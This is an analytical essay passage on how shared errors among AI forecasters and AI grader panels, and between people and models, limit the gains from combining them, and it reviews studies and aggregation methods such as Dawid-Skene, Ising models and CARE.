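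These figures are rough estimates, not Spiro's own results, and they depend heavily on the benchmark. If a better forecaster could have scored 0.06 on the full set of questions, the average correlation would be 0.64 instead of 0.52. The estimate could also be too high, because the crowd had information that wasn't in the prompt. If the best possible forecast from the material in the prompt would have scored 0.11, the average correlation would be 0.29. But the models' training data probably covered many of the events, so they had more information than the prompt contained. A correlation of about 0.5 therefore seems a reasonable guess, though the true figure could easily be 0.2 higher or lower.

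### Newer models

Several 2026 studies include newer models than Spiro's, but their measures don't separate shared mistakes from chance or from ordinary agreement.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares four Claude models and two Qwen models. On events after the training cutoffs, the average correlation between squared errors was 0.75 for pairs of Claude models, 0.56 for the two Qwen models and 0.53 for pairs with one of each. Having the same developer may not fully explain the higher correlation among Claude models, because the two Qwen models also have the same developer and their errors were hardly more alike than those of a mixed pair. Accuracy could also explain part of the difference. As forecasters improve, their own mistakes shrink but the error from chance, which they share, stays the same. Chance then makes up more of their remaining error, so the correlation tends to rise.

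In the study by Aitchison and colleagues, three leading models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5, made similar forecasts. Grok 4 differed from them, as did a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b with extra training on forecasting questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. Removing either from the best team lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, compared with about 1.7 for removing Grok 4, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The three similar models may share knowledge as well as mistakes, and Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot distinguish the two.

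The highest error correlation, 0.96, comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" more than 95% of the time. Zhang concludes that the three models together were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

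This is the same problem as with the two perfect coin forecasters. Three analysts who always say "buy" are all right when a stock rises and all wrong when it falls, even if they did their research independently. If a stock is more likely to rise than fall, "buy" is also the best call each time. The data also leave out some of the disagreement, because Zhang does not count "hold" as a call. DeepSeek said "sell" in 27% of its calls, so most of those must have come when at least one of the other models made no call. Probabilities would have been more informative, since three models that all say "buy" might put the chance of a rise at 51%, 60% and 80%.

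Sources that forecast the same outcomes don't always have such highly correlated errors. *TimeSeek* (2026) compares ten models with prediction markets and reports correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of their errors. These figures ignore the direction of each error, so they aren't directly comparable with Spiro's.

### What could make the errors alike?

Models could make similar errors because of the common training text, similar post-training and shared search results described earlier. Similar architecture and human biases learned from the training text could also contribute. Spiro's study does not separate these causes.

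Shared search results are the easiest cause to separate from the others. Neither Spiro's models nor those in the Fermi study searched for information, so shared search results cannot explain those correlations. They could still add to the correlation in systems that do search. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that agents with identical evidence make nearly identical errors, and shows in a simplified model that splitting the evidence among agents leaves some independent error for averaging to cancel. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that giving agents different evidence also prevents herding when they discuss a question. But models can read the same material differently. Aitchison and colleagues gave models fixed prompts that already contained the search results, and Grok 4 still differed from the others.

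The prompt is another shared influence. Ali detected no pattern in one model's errors across questions when the model answered each question independently, but did detect one when all the questions in a run used the same worked examples or random seed. Spiro tried other prompts on some of the questions and saw similar results, so the wording probably wasn't the main cause there.

Nearly all major language models are transformers, so this shared design might explain their shared errors. Goel and colleagues tested this with Mamba, a design that processes text differently. In the versions without instruction tuning, a Mamba model and a transformer from the same family, Falcon, had a CAPA of 0.06 with each other. The Falcon transformer had a CAPA of only 0.04 with Llama and 0.02 with Mistral, which are transformers from other developers. This suggests that a developer's data and training matter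 more than the design, but the test included only one Mamba model, and all of these values are small.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small models of three designs on the same text in the same order. From early in training, the models' log-probabilities for words correlated at 0.93 or higher, even between different designs. So changing the design alone may do little to make predictions differ. But these correlations are between predictions rather than errors, and much of the agreement reflected simple facts that any competent model of English would agree on, such as how common a word is.

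The argument that training text is the main cause of shared errors often relies on ruling out other causes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), for example, reports that four language model families made similar errors about the features of 300 writing systems. It attributes these errors to training on the same web text because the models have different developers and training methods. But the models might have similar designs or post-training, so this comparison cannot identify the cause. A proper test must change only the training data.

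*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test on much simpler models. The researchers trained models on borrower records and US census data to predict different facts about the same person, such as whether they had a job and whether they had health insurance. In one condition, all the models learned from the same people. In the other, each model learned from a separate group drawn from the same population. The researchers then compared how often every model was wrong about the same person with how often that would happen if the errors were independent.

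Sharing the training data generally made these joint failures more common, even though the models' individual error rates were almost the same either way. In some tests, however, separate data produced as many joint failures or more. The results with shared and separate data also became more alike as the training sets grew, because large samples from the same population contain much the same patterns. If this carries over to language models, two companies that collect separate but very large samples of the web may still produce models that make the same mistakes.

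The same researchers also tested shared pretrained models, with mixed results. Image classifiers trained only on a set of celebrity photographs failed together more often than classifiers built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a much larger collection. Sharing a pretrained model can therefore reduce shared errors if it keeps classifiers from learning the quirks of a narrow dataset.

A more specific version of the same explanation is that the models may have learned human biases from their training text. Spiro found that the models' errors by topic resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT, although the comparison covered only five topics. People also tend to pull their estimates toward the middle of a range, as the models did in the Fermi study, but this is weak evidence that the models inherited the tendency. A good estimator with limited knowledge should also move extreme guesses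 toward typical values, so a model could do this without having learned it from people.

Post-training may also make models more similar. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. In their comparison of designs, the CAPA between the Falcon and Llama transformers was 0.04 for the base versions and 0.17 for the tuned ones. For Falcon and Mistral, it was 0.02 and 0.16. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data. However, CAPA also depends on confidence. It is 0 for two identical models that split their probability evenly between two options, and 1 for two that are certain of every answer. Tuning could therefore raise CAPA by making models more confident, even if their preferred answers stay the same.

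The fine-tuned forecaster in Aitchison and colleagues' study suggests that post-training can also make models differ. But the study did not compare it with the original gpt-oss-120b, whose forecasts may already have been unusual. A better test would be to give copies of one base model different post-training and compare their errors with those of the untuned original. Testing the effect of training text would cost far more, because it would mean training several large models from scratch on different text while keeping their design and post-training the same.

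## What is a panel of AI graders worth?

A grader has an easier job than a forecaster because it judges what has already happened. Developers use AI graders when there is too much material for people to read, for example to decide whether a model's answers were harmful, whether an agent cheated on a task or whether a forecast event took place. The verdicts can also affect the release decision indirectly, because a forecaster who reads that a new model gave harmful answers in 2% of tests is relying on whoever graded the tests.

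In experiments, AI graders on a panel catch one another's mistakes much less often than the same number of independent graders would, because they tend to go wrong on the same items.

### From votes to a probability

To turn verdicts into a probability, a developer needs two figures for each grader: the share of harmful outputs it flags and the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. Suppose that one output in 100 is harmful, and that each of three graders flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 5% of the harmless ones. A flag is 18 times as likely for a harmful output as for a harmless one, so it multiplies the odds by 18. A pass multiplies them by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. If the graders' errors are independent given the truth, three flags give odds of

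1/99 × 18 × 18 × 18 = 58.9,

which is a probability of 98.3%. Two flags and a pass give only 25.6%, although a majority vote would treat the two cases alike.

Now suppose a usually innocent chemical term tends to make all three graders flag an output. Among 10,000 outputs, each grader still flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. But all three flag the same 85 harmful outputs and the same 450 harmless ones. Of the 535 outputs with three flags, only 16% are harmful. The developer's figures are all correct, but the formula still gives 98.3%.

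*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) constructs a more extreme case. Three graders vote no, yes and yes on a question where both answers were equally likely beforehand. The independence formula gives "yes" a probability of 96.8%, but the correct figure is 3.8%. The first and third graders usually vote alike, so this pattern of votes is rare, and it is 25 times rarer when the true answer is yes than when it is no. This example is less typical than the one with the chemical term, because these two graders usually vote for the wrong answer.

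### Nine graders from seven families

Kohli measured how far a real panel of nine AI graders, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, falls short of independence. In two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the graders read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations for a short sequence of events. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of these three datasets. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In a fourth test, the graders chose the better of two chatbot answers for 1,000 items from RewardBench, which has fixed labels.

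| Dataset | Effective number | Panel's accuracy | Best single grader | Prediction for independent graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the phi coefficient averaged 0.391 across pairs of graders. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels made almost no difference, and asking the graders to reason step by step lowered the effective number of graders to 1.94.

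Kohli estimates that human panels would have effective numbers of 5.79 on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item from the 100 people's answers. The comparison also favours people, because their most common answer is counted as correct. A large enough human panel would therefore be right on every item, whatever biases its members shared.

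Choosing graders from different companies helped little. On MNLI, the two pairs from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. The gap between same-family and mixed pairs was larger on RewardBench, but still only 0.11. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) nevertheless recommends mixing families in higher-risk uses. It calculates that if three graders each err 15% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time. With independent errors the figure would be 6.1%, not the review's 5.7%, which leaves out the cases where all three are wrong. The same calculation with Kohli's MNLI correlations gives 10.0% for graders from one family and 9.5% for a mixed panel.

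Larger panels of newer models have done no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on items from the same three human-labelled datasets. The effective number was between 1.97 and 2.23. It was 1.68 for another panel of 32 that judged whether online comments were toxic.

### Shared mistakes or a shared reading?

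Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes. Of the 51 MNLI items that all nine of Kohli's graders got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. In about half of the 51 cases the panel answered "contradiction", although this was the most common human answer on only 16.5% of all items. The models may apply a broader definition of contradiction than people do. Safety graders could likewise share a definition of "harmful" that differs from the developer's.

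Ambiguity also makes the prediction of 94% too optimistic. Kohli's simulation gives a grader the same chance of being right on every item with the same label and level of difficulty (easy, medium or hard). But there are probably items on which any sensible grader would tend to pick the minority answer, and adding more independent graders would not help on those items. The three difficulty levels explained 6.8% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. Ten levels explained 13.5%, and better measures of difficulty might explain more.

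But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. On 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.67, and on RewardBench, which has fixed labels, it was even lower. Mistakes in those labels probably explain only part of this. If 2% of them were wrong and each grader erred on 10% of items, the wrong labels alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.15, while Kohli measured 0.44.

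Li and colleagues compare the 32 models' votes with the full spread of human opinion rather than with a single right answer. The votes match that spread as closely as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI, 3.4 on AlphaNLI and 1.5 on the toxic comments. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raises the first three figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

### Better than the average grader

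An earlier study by Verga and colleagues (2024) found that panels of smaller models outperformed single large graders, but Kohli explains that it compared panels with the average grader, not the best one. Kohli's own panel also beat its average member, with the majority right on 72.0% of MNLI items and members right on 67.5% on average. Beating the best member is much harder. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) tested majority votes among three models on three other benchmarks, and the vote beat the best of the three in only 10%, 5% and 0.6% of combinations.

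The average grader may be the fairer comparison for a developer, who can't know which grader is best without labelled outputs. The best grader also changes from task to task. In Kohli's tests, it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. Even if a majority vote is no more accurate than a good grader, it offers some protection against relying on a bad one.

A developer with labelled outputs can also choose graders whose errors differ. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two of them with less accurate models. In all eight tests, the best replacement made the majority vote more accurate, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. But they chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

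### Did the event happen?

Prediction markets need someone to decide how each question turned out, much as a safety developer may need to establish whether an incident occurred. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models resolve 1,189 questions from the exchange Kalshi. They were DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-5 Nano in the text and GPT-4o in the tables. Each was right on 81% to 82% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 91%, but it was right on 82.9%. The errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent graders.

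All three models read the same search results, which probably accounts for some of the overlap. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten articles mentioned it, and all three models answered no.

Kota also tried a version in which the models read one another's reasoning and then voted again. Accuracy fell to 76.1%. Most of the drop must have come before the discussion, perhaps because this version used different prompts. Kota suggests that confidently wrong models persuaded the others, but persuasion can explain very little of the drop, because the models changed only 88 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers.

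### When every grader agrees

A unanimous verdict is better evidence than a split one, but much weaker than it would be if the graders' errors were independent. Kohli's nine graders all agreed on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent graders would have been right on more than 99.9%. When at least one grader dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

Three independent graders, each 82% accurate, would agree on 56% of questions and be right on 99% of those. Kota's three models agreed on 82% of questions and were right on 88.3% of those. Their unanimous verdicts were right 97.9% of the time when their stated confidence was above the median, compared with 75.4% when it was lower. When the models split, confidence made almost no difference, and the majority was right only 57.8% of the time.

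A human reviewer who saw only the cases where graders disagree would miss the mistakes that all the graders share. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on factual claims, some of which contained a wrong number or name. Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, the three graders unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with a wrong number, 3.1 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. They unanimously accepted 3.1% of those with a wrong name, 18.1 times the expected rate. A developer should look at the rate as well as the ratio, because the ratio was higher for wrong names even though unanimous mistakes about them were rarer.

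Zhou and Lin then compared ways of catching these mistakes. On the full set of claims with wrong numbers, a majority vote accepted 42.7% of the false ones. Having the graders check split verdicts against a trusted reference reduced this to 20.1%. Having them check every claim the majority had accepted reduced it to zero, with about half as many checks as verifying every claim would require.

The checks were easy because these references directly contradicted the false claims. In a harder test with scientific claims, larger models accepted 44 of 190 false claims by majority vote, 21 of them unanimously. When they checked the accepted claims against the abstracts of published papers, only two false ones remained. A safety developer may have no such reference for judging whether an answer is dangerous.

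### Methods for combining labels

Without labelled outputs, a developer doesn't know the graders' error rates. The Dawid-Skene method, published in 1979, estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Treat the majority verdict on each output as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each grader's error rates by comparing its verdicts with the provisional answers.
3. Use these rates in the formula for independent graders to calculate a new probability for each output.
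4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the figures settle.

This method can go wrong when graders share errors. Graders that make the same mistakes agree with one another, so they look accurate in step 2 and gain weight in step 3. This moves the provisional answers even closer to the shared mistakes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues drop the independence assumption and use an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets. It has one number for each grader, describing how readily that grader flags an output, and one for each pair, describing how strongly the two tend to flag together. All of these numbers can differ between harmful and harmless outputs. For three graders, the log-odds that an output is harmful are

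b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + c₁₂v₁v₂ + c₁₃v₁v₃ + c₂₃v₂v₃,

where each v is 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass. Each a is the difference between a grader's number for harmful outputs and its number for harmless ones, and each c is the same difference for a pair.

If each pair of graders is linked as strongly on harmful outputs as on harmless ones, every c is zero and the rule is a linear weighted vote whose weights already account for the dependence. Otherwise the pair terms remain and the rule is quadratic. In the example with the chemical term, the graders are linked more strongly on harmless outputs, so the pair terms would be negative and lower the probability after three flags.

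The quadratic rule can treat agreement itself as evidence. Suppose that graders vote at random on harmless outputs but all vote the same way, whether yes or no, on harmful ones. A single vote is then uninformative, but a unanimous vote suggests that the output is harmful. The drawback is that the rule requires estimating many quantities, 42 for six graders and 1,056 for 32, not counting the constant b.

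*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for hidden influences on the graders' scores. For example, if all the graders prefer long answers, length will raise their scores together, just as quality does. CARE first finds which graders' scores remain related after allowing for all the other graders. It then separates this pattern into a few direct links between particular graders and a few hidden factors that affect many of them. There are two versions. CARE-SVD extracts the factors from relationships between pairs of graders. CARE-Tensor forms three groups of graders, with no direct links between the groups, and examines how the groups' scores vary together.

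Finally, CARE by default identifies quality as the factor behind most of the shared variation in scores. If a shared bias affects the scores more than quality does, CARE will misidentify that bias as quality.

| Task | Study | Majority vote | Weights that assume independence | Methods that model dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Kohli | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.4% (correlation-based weights) |
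| AlphaNLI | Kohli | 88.7% | 89.5% | 86.2% (correlation-based weights) |
| Toxic comments | Balasubramanian and colleagues | 69% | 72% | 77% (linear Ising), 79% (quadratic Ising) |
| Toxic comments | Zhao and colleagues | 69.1% | 73.5% | 77.8% (CARE-SVD), 74.9% (CARE-Tensor) |
| Safer of two answers | Zhao and colleagues | 69.8% | 54.8% | 69.0% (CARE-SVD), 73.1% (CARE-Tensor) |

The gains on toxic comments are substantial, with the quadratic Ising rule removing about a third of the errors a majority vote makes. The other results are less consistent. When the task was to pick the safer of two answers, Dawid-Skene was 15 points less accurate than a majority vote, and only one version of CARE beat the majority. A developer without labels would not know which version to use. The largest gain reported for CARE is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with a majority vote, but the reduction is only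 9% compared with a plain average of the same scores.

Kohli is more pessimistic. Dawid-Skene and accuracy-based weights closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's performance and that predicted for independent graders, even though the accuracy-based weights came from labelled data. Weights based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can recover the missing independence. That conclusion is too strong, because the effective number describes a plain average, and Kohli tested neither the Ising model nor CARE.

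The results are also hard to compare, because a method can remove a third of the majority vote's errors and still fall far short of what independent graders would achieve. Neither Balasubramanian and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report how their methods compare with independent graders. Li and colleagues have published their 32 models' votes, so researchers could test all the methods on the same panel.

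### What a few human labels add

A few hundred human labels can show which grader is best at the task, which of CARE's factors represents quality, and how often the graders err together. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of graders on MNLI settled after about 200 to 300 items.

When harm is rare, it is more useful for the developer to label outputs on which the graders agree than a random sample of all outputs. If 1% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 300 contains only about three harmful ones. In the example with the chemical term, checking 100 outputs with three flags would turn up about 16 harmful ones instead of the 98 that the formula predicts. If people check 300 randomly chosen outputs that every grader passed and find no harm, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such outputs are harmful. This holds however the graders' errors are related, provided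 that the people judge correctly.

These checks go out of date when the outputs change. Zhou and Lin found one kind of false claim that their panel rarely accepted, then replaced those claims with other kinds. The panel then accepted up to 43% of the false claims. A new check with 95 true and 95 false claims gave a warning in nine of ten trials when a tenth of the false claims had been replaced by ones with wrong numbers. It gave a warning in only three or four of ten when the replacements were wrong names or false scientific claims.

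Ambiguous outputs need labels from several people, because when there are only a few labels, chance makes the graders' errors look more alike. On one of Li and colleagues' measures of how much the graders' errors differ, the MNLI panel was equivalent to 4.2 people with all 100 labels per item, but only 3.4 with five.

The number of human labels that AI graders can save is also limited. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when graders are no more capable than the model they judge, no method of correcting their bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers will often have only such graders when they test their most capable model.

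## Do AI and human errors differ enough for each to correct the other?

Panels of only AI models or AI graders gain little from extra members, because the members tend to err together. People might add more if they err on different questions than the models do, or in the opposite direction. Most of the evidence comes from forecasting. It suggests that combining people with models can bring a modest gain, which a developer can lose by letting people see a model's answer before they give their own.

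### Relative accuracy in 2026

Until 2025 the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of the best AI systems. Metaculus runs a recurring tournament, FutureEval, in which ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and the ten best AI forecasting systems ("bots") answer the same questions as teams. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question, which means they typically gave the outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. In spring 2026, Metaculus found a gap of only 1.25 points over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer. Neither 2026 gap is statistically significant.

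Larger teams of bots did much worse. All 274 bots together trailed the Pros by 12.08 points in the summer. In the spring, the top bot alone was 4.51 points behind, teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind, and performance declined from there until it levelled off at around 50 bots. Metaculus added bots to these teams in order of rank, so each larger team included weaker bots. A median protects against a few bad bots, but not against many weak ones that err in the same direction.

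The Pros and the top ten bots still differ considerably on individual questions. The confidence interval for the spring result implies a standard deviation of about 18 points in the score, so on a typical question one team gave the actual outcome a probability about a fifth higher than the other did. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

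A plain average of the two teams' forecasts would have gained little, despite the apparent room for each team to correct the other. Averaging two probabilities improves on the mean of their separate log scores by about one eighth of the squared difference between those scores. Here that gain is 0.18²/8, or about 0.004, which is 0.4 points on Metaculus's scale. The average would therefore have scored about 0.2 points below the Pros alone in the spring. In the summer, it would have scored about 0.3 points above them if the teams differed by as much on each question. These estimates are rough, partly because about a quarter of the questions asked for a number.

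The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, points the same way. ForecastBench is a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. But the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated, although they normally do better in teams. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.)

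AI systems that match top human forecasters on traditional questions may not match them on safety questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the abilities that still need testing. A developer who asks how much a safeguard would lower the risk from a new model is asking for a conditional forecast.

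### When the AI's answer is sure to help

Two equally accurate sources can make the same mistakes, so the developer can't decide from accuracy alone how far an AI's answer should move an expert's estimate. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) work out when moving the estimate is certain to help.

Byun and Wilder's basic model has an unknown quantity θ, such as the share of novices who would succeed at a laboratory task, measured from its average. The expert's estimate H and the AI's estimate A each depend on θ and contain normally distributed errors. They scale H so that it is the best estimate the developer can make without the AI. The combined estimate is H + bA, where b is a fixed weight, and the aim is to reduce the mean squared error.

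Adding bA changes the mean squared error by

−2b × Cov(θ − H, A) + b² × Var(A).

Cov is the covariance, which measures how much two quantities vary together. If the first term is negative, the total is also negative when b is small enough. The AI's estimate therefore helps whenever it has nonzero covariance with θ − H, the amount by which the expert's estimate falls short of the truth.

A developer who knows this covariance can always give b the right sign, which is sometimes negative. If the AI repeats the expert's mistakes more than it tracks the truth, a high answer from the AI suggests that the expert's estimate is too high, and the developer should move away from the AI's answer. So when the developer knows the joint behaviour of the two sources, any new information in the AI's estimate is useful, even if the AI shares many of the expert's errors.

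Combining the estimates is harder when the developer doesn't know how accurate the AI is. Byun and Wilder assume that the developer knows how the expert's estimates relate to the truth and how the two sources' estimates relate to each other. The developer can easily learn the second by putting hundreds of questions to both sources. Learning how the AI's estimates relate to the truth requires outcomes, which may be slow or expensive to obtain. Without them, the developer may not know whether to move toward the AI's answer or away from it.

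Some positive weight on the AI guarantees a gain if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ) / Var(H).

Here δ is the lowest covariance between the AI's estimate and the truth that the developer considers possible, and γ is the highest possible covariance between the expert's and the AI's errors. The fraction is the share of the variation in the expert's estimates that comes from error. The condition requires the errors that the two sources share to be small compared with the AI's lowest possible covariance with the truth, and the limit is stricter for a more accurate expert. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the condition holds as long as δ is positive.

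Under these assumptions, the condition simplifies to Cov(H, A) < δ. This means the AI's estimates must be certain to covary more with the truth than with the expert's estimates.

For example, suppose θ has a variance of 1 and the expert explains half of it, leaving a mean squared error of 0.50. The AI's estimates also have a variance of 1, and the developer is sure only that their correlation with the truth is at least 0.4. The right-hand side of the condition is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the two sources' errors are uncorrelated, using the AI is guaranteed to lower the mean squared error by at least 0.04, to 0.46. If their covariance could be as high as 0.1, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.01, and at 0.2 it disappears. That limit corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.44. If the expert explained 80% of the variance, the limit would be a correlation of only about 0.22.

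Byun and Wilder show that the same condition is sufficient for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to pursue a project. Their rule overrules the expert only when every relationship the decision maker considers possible supports doing so. A release decision has a similar form.

But a guarantee is a demanding standard, and a developer who thinks the AI is probably good could reasonably use its answer without one. Even a short track record would rule out some of the worst possibilities.

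### How alike the errors are

Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The errors had a correlation of 0.96 on ForecastBench questions, for which they had 7,383 human forecasts, and 0.22 on predictions of effect sizes in 43 social-science survey experiments.

The first figure, which suggests that people and models are almost interchangeable, is doubtful. The human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514, more than twice the 0.25 for always answering 50%. To do so badly, forecasters would have to be confidently wrong most of the time. Other results make that implausible. For example, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) lists a Brier score of 0.145 for the general public's median forecast on an earlier set of ForecastBench questions. Individuals do worse than the median forecast, but not usually by that much.

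Two other figures also look odd. A simple recalibration cut the human error from 0.514 to 0.154, so 70% of that error had little to do with what people knew about each event. When Byun and Wilder told the model to reason like a contrarian, its error fell by about half, from 0.451 to 0.216. Something in the scale or coding of the forecasts may have distorted the human and model errors in the same way, which would make them highly correlated regardless of what people and models knew. Chance in the outcomes would raise the correlation further, as it did for the two perfect coin forecasters. The 0.96 correlation is therefore poor evidence about how many mistakes people and models share.

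ForecastBench also gives people and models a common source of error. About half of its questions for AI systems come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and on these it has shown the current price or crowd forecast to the superforecasters and many of the models. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, quotes a superforecaster who thought a market price of 36% was about right. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. If an expert and a model both stay close to the same price, their agreement adds almost no information beyond the price.

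Many of the models would have scored better by copying the market price exactly. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market, although this comparison uses a price ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw.

The correlation of 0.22 from the social-science experiments is easier to believe because each effect is an average over many participants, so chance contributes less to the errors. The model still added little, because it was much less accurate than the people. Recalibrating the human predictions halved their mean squared error, from 0.0104 to 0.0052. Adding the model's predictions reduced the error by only another 3%.

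Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the prompt. They told the models to predict and correct human errors, to argue against the expected answer, to depart from people's reasoning or their own first thoughts, or to rely on less information. Only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task turned a positive correlation negative. Asking the models directly to correct human errors on ForecastBench raised the correlation to 0.995.

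Only the contrarian prompt succeeded, and only on the social-science experiments, where the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's squared error rose by 23%, but the combined estimate improved and was 6% better than the recalibrated human predictions. A developer who chose between prompts only by the model's accuracy would have rejected the one that helped people most. However, with 43 experiments and many attempts, this result could be luck.

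More accurate models might leave people with less to correct. Jeddi and colleagues (2026) found that the more accurate a model is, the more closely its forecasts track those of human crowds. Some of this may be because accurate forecasts tend to agree, so the finding doesn't prove that better models share more human mistakes. But the closer a model's forecasts are to a crowd's, for whatever reason, the less averaging them can improve accuracy.

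### Gains and losses from combining

The AIA Forecaster provides some of the best evidence that a less accurate source can improve a better one. In this system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, several AI agents search the news separately, a supervisor agent resolves their disagreements, and a statistical correction moves the result away from 50%. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 prediction-market questions about politics, economics and technology, at five dates for each. Its Brier score was 0.126, worse than the 0.111 of the market price, which is a human crowd's forecast, but a mixture of the two was more accurate than either.

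The AI had about a third of the weight in that mixture, which is enough to estimate how closely the errors matched. If m and a are the mean squared errors of the market and the AI, and c is the covariance of their errors, the best weight on the AI is

(m − c) / (m + a − 2c).

If we ignore average bias, a weight of one third on the AI implies a covariance of 0.095 and an error correlation of about 0.81. The best mixture would then have a Brier score of about 0.106, 5% lower than the market's. With these two Brier scores, the AI would deserve some weight at any correlation below 0.94, so a high raw correlation between human and AI errors doesn't make the AI useless. Much of this correlation must come from chance in the outcomes.

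The result also shows that the market's price could have been improved. If it had been the best attainable forecast, the covariance would have equalled the market's error of 0.111, and the AI would have received no weight. The exact weight is uncertain, however, because the 1,610 forecasts cover only 322 separate events.

On a set of 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, averaging the AI's forecasts with the market price made them worse. The AI scored 0.075 and the market 0.097. This is possibly because the AI had already used the price, so averaging counted it twice. Alur and colleagues report that the system scored 0.085 without the market price in its prompt and 0.075 with it.

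Mixing people and models also failed in a 2026 tournament on the prospects of new business ventures, where the mixtures did worse than the best model. The best model is hard to beat, since nobody knows in advance which one it will be. But a plain average can also lose because one side is much weaker. Even if two sources' errors are unrelated, their average beats the better source only when the weaker one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it must be less than 1.7 times as large. In the social-science experiments, the model's error was more than five times that of the recalibrated human predictions, so a plain average would have made those predictions worse, although giving the model a small weight improved them somewhat.

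A developer can use human and model estimates to correct each other when the two are similarly accurate and some of their errors differ. The developer can fairly easily check accuracy on recent questions, but keeping the errors different is harder because experts increasingly use the same models whose estimates are being combined with theirs.

### When people consult the models first

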